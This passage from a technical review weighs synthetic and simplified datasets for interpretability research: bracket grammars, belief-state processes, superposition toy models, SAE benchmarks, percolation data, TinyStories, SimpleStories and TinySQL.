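Dyck languages are a special case of context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, every rule also has a probability. For example, a noun phrase might become "the" plus a noun 70% of the time, and "the" plus a noun, "near" and another noun phrase the other 30%. Rules like these, applied repeatedly, can produce "the dogs near the cat bark". The generating process also records the sentence's parse tree, which groups the words into phrases and links "bark" to "dogs" rather than "cat". A network that reads the sentence from left to right should track the parts of the tree that affect what can come next.

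Sharma and colleagues used a simple template of this kind. Each sentence had one subject and up to three other nouns, and the network had to choose a verb that agreed with the subject. Its accuracy was above 99% regardless of the number of other nouns. Blocking attention from the verb position to the subject lowered accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth run, the network evidently had another way to get the answer, even though the template was meant to allow only one.

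A network can't always infer the recorded tree from the string. For example, suppose a grammar has two rules, which replace S with either two copies of S or the letter "a". The string "aaa" then has two possible trees, since either the first two letters or the last two can form a group. A string of ten letters has 4,862. If a probe fails to recover the tree the generator used, that failure isn't evidence of a flaw in the network. Researchers should use a grammar that gives each complete string only one tree, or compare the network with the probabilities of all the possible trees.

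Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used much harder grammars in the first part of *Physics of Language Models*. Their strings run to hundreds of tokens, and short stretches are ambiguous, so a parser has to consider many possibilities. The standard method is dynamic programming, which fills in a table of what each stretch could be and builds the longer entries from the shorter ones. A string of 300 tokens has 45,150 stretches. GPT-style networks learned these grammars accurately. The researchers could read the tree structure from the networks' internal activations, and the attention patterns resembled the flow of information in dynamic programming.

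That is impressive, but a resemblance doesn't show that a network fills in such a table. The bracket experiments suggest caution. Attention patterns there could look meaningful without being necessary, and researchers could read a variable from the network yet find that removing it at that point didn't affect the output.

Small grammars are also useful for testing tools. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) tests methods that measure which tokens jointly influence a prediction. These methods replace a token to see what it contributes, and an unnatural replacement can distort the result. With a small grammar, researchers can list every string up to a certain length and draw replacements that the rules allow. On a bracket grammar, one way of choosing replacements produced a perfect score, but it relied on a fixed mapping between brackets, and the paper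 notes that it is unclear what the equivalent would be in natural language. A perfect score on a grammar may therefore be due more to the grammar than to the tool.

### From associative recall to trees

Associative recall is a simpler task that researchers often use to compare network architectures. A network receives a list of pairs such as "A 4, B 7, C 2" and then has to output "7" when given "B". Transformers typically solve it with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

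In associative recall, each answer comes directly after its cue, so the task involves little structure beyond adjacency. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds Associative Treecall, a version that uses a probabilistic context-free grammar to give the task a hierarchy closer to that of language. The aim was to find out whether the paper's findings about different architectures depended on the simple format.

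On plain recall, transformers stored the pairs with induction heads as they processed the list. Most of the state space models tested, alternatives to transformers that compress their input into a fixed-size state, linked the cue to its answer only at the end. The same architectures succeeded on the tree version, each using the same mechanism. The grammar therefore made the evidence more convincing without changing the conclusion. That counts in favour of the simpler task, although this was clear only after running both.

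### Hidden Markov processes and belief states

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The generator records the states, but a network usually can't recover them with certainty because several states can emit the same token. It can at most compute the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These probabilities form the belief state, which contains all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones.

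Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the process stays in its current state 90% of the time. A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3. Before the first token, the two states are equally likely. If the first token is a 1, the probability that it came from A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.727$$

The process may then switch, so the probability of being in A for the next token is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682. The probability that the next token is a 1 is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 ≈ 0.641. The probability of being in A for the token after that rises to 0.781 if the next token is a 1 and falls to 0.404 if it is a 0.

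Order matters here as it does with brackets. After "1, 0" the belief in A is 0.404, but after "0, 1" it is 0.505. A network that only counted symbols would give both sequences the same prediction. But the correct predictions differ by only five percentage points, so predicting their average would raise the loss on these inputs by about 0.001. Researchers should check how much exact belief tracking lowers the loss on a dataset before they expect to find it in a network.

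Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on data from such processes. When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers found that a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle reproduced this pattern, although the networks were trained only to predict the next token.

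In the two-state example, the probability of a 1 is 0.3 plus half the belief in A. The prediction therefore determines the belief, and the map may merely recover the network's output. A better test uses different beliefs that give the same next-token probabilities. Suppose a process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a 1 if exactly one of them was a 1 and a 0 otherwise. After the first bit, the second is 50/50 whatever the first one was, but the network has to retain the first to predict the third. Shai and colleagues studied a process like this and found the belief geometry spread across several layers, which is much stronger evidence that the network represents more than its next prediction.

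A linear map doesn't show how the network computes the belief. The textbook method updates the belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel. The map also doesn't show that later layers use the information it extracts, as the experiments on bracket depth demonstrate.

### Synthetic grammars and the six criteria

The process that generates a synthetic grammar's data is fully known, but the training examples may not reveal all of it. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write paths through a network of points. If the training paths to C passed through B, and those to D passed through C but never B, the transformers tended not to learn that B also leads to D. A researcher looking for the full map inside them would be looking for something they had never learned. It is better to work out what the training data alone supports.

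One of the main attractions of synthetic grammars is that researchers can control the number of bracket types, the maximum depth, the length and the probability of each rule. However, some properties of the strings are linked. In Friedman and colleagues' data, the test strings whose structures had appeared in training were much shorter than the training strings, because long structures almost never repeat. There are 16,796 possible structures at length 20 but about 35 million at length 32. They therefore split the new structures by length to separate the effect of novelty from that of length.

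Avoiding shortcuts takes more work in synthetic grammars than in modular arithmetic because many partial rules are nearly right, but researchers can generate strings on which those rules give different results.

Bracket matching has more interacting structure than modular addition because a network typically uses depth to find the right partner. But the answer still depends on a single bracket, and Sharma and colleagues suggest this may favour one sharp attention link over a distributed computation. Larger context-free grammars are better in this respect because a parser has to combine many local decisions, but they are harder to check exhaustively. A computer can run a small network on every string of length 20 with one kind of bracket, but with 20 kinds there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ valid strings of that length.

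The statistics of synthetic grammars are only partly natural. Context-free grammars capture how wholes contain parts and how distant words depend on each other, but they don't by themselves give a hierarchy of classes and subclasses like the one in Brill and Carlson's percolation data. They also contain little meaning and few facts. A network that learns 20 kinds of bracket has to memorize 20 pairs, whereas a language model stores an enormous number of associations that it can use to predict what comes next. *Failure by Interference* reports that language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close brackets using many components that make separate predictions, some reliable and some not, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the others. A network trained only on brackets has far fewer competing mechanisms, so finding its one important link doesn't show that a tool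 would work on a model with many.

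## How well do artificial sparse features serve?

Language models are thought to hold a very large number of features in superposition, but researchers have little chance to study this in small networks trained on brackets or arithmetic. Artificial sparse features are meant for studying superposition. Each input is a list of numbers rather than text or symbols, with one number for each feature, and most of the numbers are zero.

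### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The standard version goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each input *x* has *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the input into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

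$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, and the network uses the same directions to write features into *h* and to read them back. The loss is

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature *i*.

An example with two features shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has only one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability *p* = 1 − *S*. It could use the whole dimension for feature 1 and always output the average value for feature 2. The expected loss would be the variance of feature 2, *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Alternatively, the features could share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* then represents feature 1, a negative *h* represents feature 2, and the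 ReLU sets the other output to zero. This is exact unless both features are active at once, and the expected loss is *p*²/3. Sharing gives a lower loss whenever *p* is below 4/7, and the loss is about 19 times smaller when each feature is active 5% of the time.

Larger networks behave similarly. When a network with five dimensions is trained on dense data with 20 features of decreasing importance, it stores the five most important features at right angles and does not represent the other fifteen. Without the ReLU, the network does this at every level of sparsity, but with the ReLU it represents more features as sparsity rises. The less important features start to share dimensions first, initially in opposite pairs and later in more complicated arrangements. A slightly negative bias *b* helps by removing small amounts of interference before they reach the output.

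This clearly demonstrated that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The data has two limitations. In the basic set-up the features are independent, so no feature makes another more likely, and none is a special case of another. The correct output is also a copy of the input, so the network doesn't need to compute anything new from the features.

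Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can compute a few absolute values in superposition, but they mainly studied storage. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute many logical ANDs, describes the computation in such early set-ups as largely trivial. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* distinguishes storage from computation. In representational superposition, features share dimensions only to pass through a narrow part of the network. In computation in superposition, the sharing helps the network do the task, such as computing the AND of every pair of *m* features with fewer neurons than there are pairs. The paper constructs its network by hand, so it does not show whether training would produce such a network.

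### The network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

In early 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a task that seemed to answer this. A network takes 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 as input and must output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each. A residual connection carries *x* straight to the output, so the hidden layer only has to add ReLU(*x*). The hidden layer has 50 neurons to compute these 100 functions.

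The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Ignoring an active feature produces an average squared error of 1/6, so the loss per active feature would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all 100 features similarly, which a network that had picked 50 of them would not do. It appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

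*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) then used the network to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The researchers write that they were originally unsure whether the hidden layer's output weights contained one mechanism for each feature or a single mechanism for the whole layer. They were therefore testing the method on a network whose true mechanisms they did not know.

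The guess that it computed in superposition turned out to be wrong, or at least Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, make a strong case that it was. The trouble came from a fixed part of the network. Braun and colleagues had given each feature a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions and read the output back along the same directions. Random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles, but not quite. The typical overlap between two of them is about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers *x*ᵢ plus a little of each of the other 99 features, while the label contains only *x*ᵢ. To match the label, the hidden layer has to produce

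$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the mixing matrix *M* holds the overlaps with their signs reversed. Nobody had intended the second term. It isn't negligible either, because the squares of 99 overlaps of that size add up to about 0.1.

To test whether the extra term made the task harder, the researchers dropped the random directions and trained a plain hidden layer on the formula above, with *M* under their control. A random symmetric *M* reproduced the original results almost exactly. With *M* set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. As they increased *M* from zero, the loss fell almost in a straight line, then rose again at high values.

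Braun and colleagues had considered the possibility that the residual connection merely helped training find a good solution. If so, a network trained with the mixing should keep its advantage when the mixing is removed. Bhagat and colleagues trained such a network, then switched to clean labels and continued training. The loss immediately rose to at least the level of the obvious solution.

The weights support the same conclusion. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The directions that the 50 neurons read and write lie mostly in the space of the 50 eigenvectors of *M* with the highest eigenvalues. This is plausibly because the mixing makes the target larger along some combinations of features and smaller along others, so 50 neurons can concentrate on the 50 combinations that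 matter most. In clean data, no combination matters more than the others. The researchers also calculated a set of weights from *M* alone, without training, that beat the obvious solution. These weights didn't match the trained network, however, and the researchers never fully explained how that network works, which is why the title includes "probably".

The label formula, *x* + ReLU(*x*), was correct, so inspecting the dataset alone would not have revealed the problem. The artefact appears only after subtracting the contribution of the network's fixed parts. That check is easy to do, and the natural next step is to remove whatever is left over and retrain. Testing each network at several levels of sparsity would also have helped. Braun and colleagues tested each one only at the level it was trained on, which hid that networks trained on sparse inputs had learned a different solution from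 those trained on dense inputs.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Without the mixing, the dataset was clean, but the networks trained on it did nothing interesting. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the clean task but trained the network to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the usual square.

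The fourth-power loss penalizes large errors much more than the squared loss does. One error of 0.6 and nine errors of 0.2 give the same squared loss, but the single error gives nine times the fourth-power loss. Ignoring half the features produces a few large errors, while sharing neurons produces many small ones. Under the squared loss, the network handled 50 features well and ignored the rest. Under the fourth-power loss, it handled all 100 about equally well, and the obvious solution had a loss 28 times higher. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of result.

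The network uses a fairly simple mechanism in which each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The weight from a feature to a neuron is about 0.34 if the neuron is in its codeword and about −0.02 if it isn't. When a feature is negative, its codeword neurons receive a negative input and stay at zero, which is how the shared neurons compute the ReLU. The output weights are close to a pseudoinverse of the input weights (the best linear way to undo them). Two active features interfere with each other if their codewords overlap, and the network reduces the resulting error by making all its outputs somewhat too small.

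Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codewords by taking the activation values one feature produces and placing them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. The strongest output was the other feature in 100% of cases. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codewords and three numbers (the two weights and a scale for the output), and its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords they designed themselves did equally well, as long as the overlaps were small. They can't fully explain why the individual weights vary around 0.34. Neurons that serve more features have lower weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

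*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts the findings that the original network mostly exploited the mixing and that the new one does compute in superposition, and it applies its own diagnostic to the disputed models. The task was originally meant to test methods that split weights into mechanisms, and it is now a reasonable test because researchers know most of the mechanism these methods should find.

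The inputs and labels were identical under both losses, but only one loss produced superposition, so a dataset alone can't guarantee the phenomenon a researcher wants to study. The experiment also doesn't show whether training a language model favours shared neurons, because language models use a different loss, based on the probability they give to the next token.

### Why hierarchy confuses a sparse autoencoder

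Both tasks so far use independent features, but concepts in language aren't independent. The dependence between a class and its subclasses is probably the most troublesome, and it leads to two well-known faults in SAEs.

Feature splitting is the tendency, already mentioned, for broad units to break up in larger SAEs. In feature absorption, the unit for the broad concept remains but stops responding to some special cases, because a more specific unit responds to them instead. An "animal" unit might respond to cats, horses and fish but not to dogs.

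Absorption makes an SAE's activations sparser without hurting reconstruction, as the false third unit did in the earlier example with features A and B. Suppose that 10% of inputs contain an animal and 3% contain a dog. A faithful SAE activates both its "animal" and its "dog" unit on a dog, for an average of 0.13 active units per input. If the "dog" unit instead outputs the sum of the two directions, the "animal" unit can stay off for dogs. The reconstruction is still perfect and the average falls to 0.10. This is even easier than in the earlier example because a dog never occurs without an animal, so the SAE doesn't need an additional unit. The "animal" unit would then miss 30% of the animals if used as a detector.

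In a language model, a unit that fires on animals but not on dogs might also reflect a real feature for animals other than dogs. Artificial data with a built-in hierarchy removes that doubt because the true features are known.

### SynthSAEBench: artificial activations on a large scale

The researchers behind *SynthSAEBench* complain that existing tests of SAEs are either too noisy or too small. Scores on language models vary so much between training runs that a modest improvement is hard to see. Toy experiments often have fewer than ten independent features, and those that include hierarchy or correlation differ from paper to paper, so nobody can compare the results. Their own benchmark, released in February 2026, skips the network and generates the activations themselves:

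1. Every feature gets a random direction, and the generator pushes the directions slightly apart to reduce overlaps.
2. For each sample, the generator draws one number per feature from a bell curve. The feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 1.28 for a feature that should be active 10% of the time. Correlated numbers produce correlated features.
3. Each active feature gets a random strength.
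4. A feature with a parent in the hierarchy goes back to zero if the parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, the generator keeps one at random, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
5. The activation is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

Step 4 would make child features too rare, so the generator draws them with a higher probability. If a child should be active on 5% of samples and its parent is active on 20%, the generator draws the child with a probability of 25%. A further correction accounts for siblings that cancel each other.

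The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and the deepest features are three steps below the root. The most common feature has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. The frequencies follow a flatter power law than Zipf's, with the second feature about 71% as common as the first. The random correlations are weak. Under the benchmark's settings, a typical pair has a correlation of about 0.05 in step 2, which would raise the rate at which two features with 10% base rates are active together from 1% to only about 1.15%. The researchers also think that superposition and hierarchy affect their results more than correlation does.

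They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 units each and compared them with the true features. Several patterns known from language models appeared again:

- Good reconstruction doesn't imply good features. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from only their first 128, 512 or 2,048 units, matched the true features best but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their units one at a time, did the opposite.
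- SAE units detect concepts less well than probes trained on labelled examples.
- Allowing more active units per input makes each unit catch more cases of its feature but also raises more false alarms.
- Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform about equally well.

The Matryoshka design's success makes sense given absorption. If the "animal" unit is among the first 128 and the "dog" unit isn't, those 128 units have to reconstruct dogs without it, so the "animal" unit has to activate on dogs too.

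Because the true features were known, researchers also found a previously unidentified fault in Matching Pursuit SAEs. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better while matching the true features worse. They lowered the error by using accidental overlaps between directions. On a language model, a researcher would see only the better reconstruction and might count it as progress.

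Even the best SAEs are far from perfect detectors of the true features. The benchmark matches each SAE unit to the feature it detects best and scores it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the unit's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the unit catches). The best Matryoshka SAEs reached about 0.88. If precision and recall are both at that level, a unit misses about one appearance in eight, and about one in eight of its firings is false. Probes trained on the true labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the input activations do contain the information, and a simple linear classifier can extract it when trained on labels.

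SAEs fail here even though every feature is a direction by construction, and the researchers conclude that the fault must lie with the SAEs. The result does show that non-linear features, which defenders of SAEs often suggest are the cause of failures on language models, aren't needed to explain the failures. Part of the gap may come from the SAEs' width, though, because 4,096 units can't match 16,384 features one to one, and the usual training loss is then lower when units blend several features. The researchers regard the narrow width as part of the problem, since SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. Running the same test with full-width SAEs would show how much width matters.

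They also describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the benchmark is no harder than a real model in any way that matters, and it may well be harder. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. The researchers compare this with a billion features in a two-billion-parameter model, but they also calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap less than 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions. They admit that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the overlap or the depth of the hierarchy, because nobody has the true list of features for any language model. Real activations may also have properties that they haven't thought to include.

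### Percolation: a hierarchy that comes from the data

In Brill and Carlson's dataset, from a June 2026 workshop paper, most of those settings follow from percolation theory, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. Percolation theory is the branch of physics that studies how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters.

Each site on a *d*-dimensional grid is occupied with probability *p*, and occupied neighbours belong to the same cluster. The occupied sites are the possible inputs, and a cluster is a group of related inputs. When *d* is large, a random path almost never runs into itself, so the clusters contain no loops and are shaped like trees.

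Now follow a cluster outward from one of its sites. Each site has *z* neighbours, and one of them is where the path came from. That leaves *z* − 1 new ones, of which *p*(*z* − 1) are occupied on average. If this number is below one, the cluster soon dies out, and if it is above one, the cluster may grow forever. The boundary is the critical probability

$$p_c = \frac{1}{z-1}$$

A grid in 100 dimensions has *z* = 200, so *p*_c is 1/199, or about 0.5%. Brill and Carlson set *p* equal to *p*_c, which gives the data two of the natural properties they want without further choices.

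The cluster sizes follow a power law. The number of clusters of size *s* is proportional to *s*^(−5/2) for large *s*, so clusters of 1,000 points are about 316 times rarer than clusters of 100. The clusters are also low-dimensional. A random tree with *n* points is roughly √*n* steps deep, and a random walk of √*n* steps ends up about *n*^(1/4) away from its start. The number of points within a distance *r* therefore grows like *r*⁴. The clusters are four-dimensional in this sense, however many dimensions the grid has.

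The hierarchy comes from the order in which the clusters form. All the sites start out separate, each with its own latent variable, and links between neighbours are added in random order. When a link joins two groups, a new latent variable becomes the parent of the two groups' topmost ones. Every latent variable gets a random value from a normal distribution. The target for a point is the sum of the values from the top of its tree down to that point, divided by the square root of the number of values summed.

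Take three points in a row, A, B and C, and join A to B first. This creates a latent variable *u* above A and B. Joining C creates *v* above all three. With *a*, *b* and *c* for the points' own values, the targets are

$$y_A = \frac{v+u+a}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad y_B = \frac{v+u+b}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad y_C = \frac{v+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A and B share two of their three values, so their targets have a correlation of 0.67. The targets of A and C have a correlation of only 0.41. Over a large cluster, these differences in correlation give classes, subclasses and individual cases.

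No computer can fill a grid in 100 dimensions, so Brill and Carlson generate the clusters another way. To set the cluster sizes, they add points one at a time. Each new point starts a cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its size. This gives the exponent 5/2. To build a cluster of *n* points, they arrange the points in a circle in random order, each as a separate block. At every step, the algorithm picks a random point, links it to a random point in the next block around the circle, and merges the two blocks under a new latent variable. After *n* − 1 steps, this produces both the cluster and its tree of latent variables. They prove that the result has the same distribution as drawing a tree at random and adding its links in random order. The running time is almost proportional to *n*, so generating very large datasets is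 practical. Finally, a random walk through 100 dimensions gives each point its coordinates.

### What the percolation networks learned

Brill and Carlson trained networks with three MLP blocks on two datasets, a single cluster of 200,000 points and a mixture of many clusters. The table shows the share of the variation in the targets that each method predicted:

| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
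|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 51% | 39% |
| Copying the nearest known point | 94% | 86% |
| Trained network | 94% | 88% |

They then trained linear probes on the activations to read individual latent variables at every fifth level of the tree, down to level 200. These probes had consistently lower errors than probes on the raw input, so the network makes the latent variables easier to read. The advantage was greatest for latent variables that cover few points, perhaps because broad ones are already easy to read from the coordinates. The errors hardly changed from block to block, so they don't support the idea that the network adds up the tree level by level.

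These results leave much untested. A point in the large cluster has about 560 latent variables above it on average, so the probes tested only the upper part of the tree. In the mixture, the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 500 points so that each remaining cluster had enough data. By their formula for cluster sizes, this removes about 94% of the points, including most of the long tail that makes the data natural.

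The middle row of the table is more worrying. Brill and Carlson include the nearest-point method to estimate the best achievable score, and the estimate is fair. But it also means a network could score just as well through the memorization shortcut of looking up similar examples. More data wouldn't remove this shortcut, because the latent values are random and a network can learn one only by seeing points below it. The task is closer to remembering facts about overlapping categories than to running an algorithm.

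Brill and Carlson call the probing a proof of concept and say that testing particular explanations will require interventions. They also say the data has no relations between parts and wholes, no tokens, and no labels other than single numbers.

### Imitating activations or imitating data

*SynthSAEBench* imitates a network's activations, while the percolation dataset imitates the data a network learns from. If an SAE unit matches no true feature in *SynthSAEBench*, the SAE is at fault, because the true features are known to be in the activations and their directions are recorded. If an SAE fails to find a latent variable in a network trained on the percolation dataset, the network may never have represented that variable, or may have stored something related, such as a running total down the tree. Artificial activations are therefore better for comparing SAE designs.

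Artificial sparse features can't show whether any network would produce such activations. The researcher assumes that classes and subclasses become overlapping linear directions, and the SAE's score depends on that assumption. With percolation data, the network learns its own representation during training. Brill and Carlson suggest connecting the two approaches by checking whether SAEs trained on percolation networks show splitting and absorption, and by comparing those networks' activations with artificial ones. If the statistics matched, the settings in *SynthSAEBench* would have some empirical support. Otherwise, researchers could adjust the settings.

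The two also differ in how much a researcher can adjust. *SynthSAEBench* has separate settings for correlation strength, hierarchy depth and the number of dimensions, and its ablations vary them one at a time. The percolation data has almost nothing to tune, so researchers can't choose settings that favour their own method. But they also can't, for instance, weaken the hierarchy while keeping the power law to see which of the two causes absorption.

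Artificial sparse features are weakest on interacting structure. *SynthSAEBench* involves no computation, and the percolation target is a plain sum. Even in the task with 50 neurons and 100 functions, no output depends on another, so a tool could find every codeword without following a chain of steps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't yet know whether the same kind of code appears in networks with several layers, where interference from one step would carry over into the next.

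## Can simplified language and code be made clean enough?

Researchers can also start with real language or code and simplify it, instead of adding natural properties to artificial data. The result usually resembles the text that language models are trained on more than brackets or lists of numbers do. But researchers know less about how this data was generated, and they often have to clean it before a small network trained on it is worth studying.

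### TinyStories and its stock phrases

Small networks trained on ordinary text write badly. Even GPT-2 small, with around 125 million weights, rarely stays coherent beyond a few words. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Networks trained on these stories could write several fluent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar, even with fewer than 10 million weights or only one transformer block.

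This made the stories popular in interpretability, because researchers could study a small network that writes real English. Strictly speaking, though, TinyStories isn't a toy dataset, because nobody can write down the procedure GPT-4 used to turn its simple instructions into stories.

The stories are also repetitive. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara et al., 2025) found that 59% of them contain the phrase "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". A researcher who finds a component that predicts "upon" after "once" has therefore learned mostly about how stories in this dataset begin. The stories have no labels, some are duplicates, and some contain stray characters, probably from an encoding error. Apollo Research also complained that the dataset is small, in a comment quoted in the announcement of *SimpleStories*.

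### SimpleStories: two million labelled stories

Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write roughly two million stories each in English and Japanese. They filled in each prompt at random from fixed lists of 63 themes (such as betrayal), 48 topics (pirates), 23 styles (noir) and 26 narrative features (an unreliable narrator). These four settings alone allow about 1.8 million combinations. Half of the prompts also asked for a grammatical feature, such as relative clauses, and a third of them named a type of author, such as a pedant. To avoid identical openings, each prompt specified the first word's initial letter and part of speech. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the stories.

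The settings also serve as labels, but a reader wouldn't necessarily recognize them in the stories GPT-4o-mini wrote. Finke and colleagues gave the same model 200 finished stories and asked it to pick the original settings from the lists. It got the topic right 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. Random guessing would score between 2% and 4%, so the labels carry information. Some confusion is unavoidable because the lists overlap, with "hidden treasures" and "treasure hunts" as separate topics, for instance.

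Probes on the activations of networks trained on the stories recovered the labels better than GPT-4o-mini did, except in the smallest network. Probes on a network with random weights reached about 40% of the trained network's accuracy, so training had made the labels easier to recover from the activations.

SimpleStories' labels, such as a pirate theme or a twist ending, don't specify which word comes next or an algorithm a network should use to predict it. The dataset provides only part of the latent ground truth. Its task ground truth is also incomplete, because it contains only the continuation that GPT-4o-mini wrote, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

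### Are the cleaner stories easier to interpret?

Finke and colleagues claim that SimpleStories improves sample efficiency and interpretability. To test sample efficiency, they trained networks with 1.25 to 35 million weights and had a GPT model score 200 stories from each for originality, coherence, grammar and quality. Their networks did better than a TinyStories network with 68 million weights, although the TinyStories network scored nearly as well on grammar as their best network.

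Much of the improvement came from the tokenizer. Finke and colleagues used one with 4,096 tokens, while the GPT-2 tokenizer used for TinyStories has 50,257. On the same stories and architecture, switching to the smaller tokenizer raised coherence by about 27 points out of 100. They didn't build a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so their main comparison mixes the effect of the stories with that of the tokenizer.

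To measure interpretability, they trained a one-layer network on each dataset, using a type of MLP whose effects researchers can read directly from the weights. Ignoring attention, they calculated how strongly each token promotes every other token as the next one. They then sorted the 10,000 most extreme values into pieces of a single word (such as "decor" and "ations"), pairs of whole words, and everything else.

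Word pieces were common in both networks, but the TinyStories network had many more pairs of whole words. Its strongest link was from the start of a story to "once". Stray characters accounted for 6% to 10% of its extreme values. The cleaner data therefore left fewer stock phrases and encoding errors in the weights.

That measure of interpretability is useful but narrow. It leaves out attention, and therefore any computation that combines distant words, and it doesn't test whether researchers can find circuits more easily. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good substitute for researchers' own judgement of how easy a network is to work with.

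### TinySQL: database queries at five levels

SQL is a language for requesting information from databases. In *TinySQL*, a network reads a request in English and a definition giving the table's name and columns, and has to write the SQL query. For "Show me the salary from employees", the correct query is `SELECT salary FROM employees`.

*TinySQL* argues that toy tasks make it hard to validate and compare interpretability methods. Research on circuits had mostly used arithmetic or narrow language tasks such as indirect object identification, while more recent work used SAEs to look for features in large models. Few tasks suited both kinds of work. Understanding one narrow behaviour also gave researchers no obvious next step. *TinySQL* tries to provide one by making the task harder in two separate ways.

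The SQL commands have five levels:

1. Select columns from a table.
2. Sort the results.
3. Calculate counts, sums or averages.
4. Filter the rows.
5. Join two tables.

The requests are worded in three ways. The base version uses the exact names in the table definition, the synonym version replaces many of them with synonyms, and the natural version allows freer phrasing. The researchers built nine of the fifteen possible combinations of level and wording, with 100,000 examples each. All five levels have a synonym version, but only the first three have a base version and only the first has a natural one.

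They then fine-tuned three existing models with 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The smallest, which has two layers and had already been trained on TinyStories, produced exactly the right query more than 85% of the time on the third level with synonyms, though an appendix gives its score on the third level as 63%. The larger two scored above 98% on most variants.

### The copying shortcut

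The researchers noticed a shortcut when they changed a name in either the request or the table definition, so that the two conflicted, and checked whether the smallest model's query was still right. The model took the table name from the definition and the column names from the request. This works in the base version because the request already contains the exact column names, so the model can copy them without working out which column the user means.

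In the synonym version, the request might say "earnings" when the column is called "salary", so copying the word would query a column that doesn't exist. The generator replaces only half of the column names, so copying still gets about half of one-column queries right, but only about one in eight three-column queries.

Synonyms don't remove the shortcut for table names. Up to the fourth level, each example has only one table, so the model can copy the table's name from the definition even when the request uses a synonym.

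Some requests also seem ambiguous. Two examples in the paper ask for results "ordered by" certain columns without giving a direction, but the expected query sorts from high to low in one and from low to high in the other. If the full dataset contains many such cases, even a perfect model would have to guess the direction, and researchers shouldn't expect to find an algorithm that determines it.

### Circuits that work only in the small model

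To find circuits, the researchers used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching each connection separately. It estimates how much patching a connection would change the measure of performance *L* as

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

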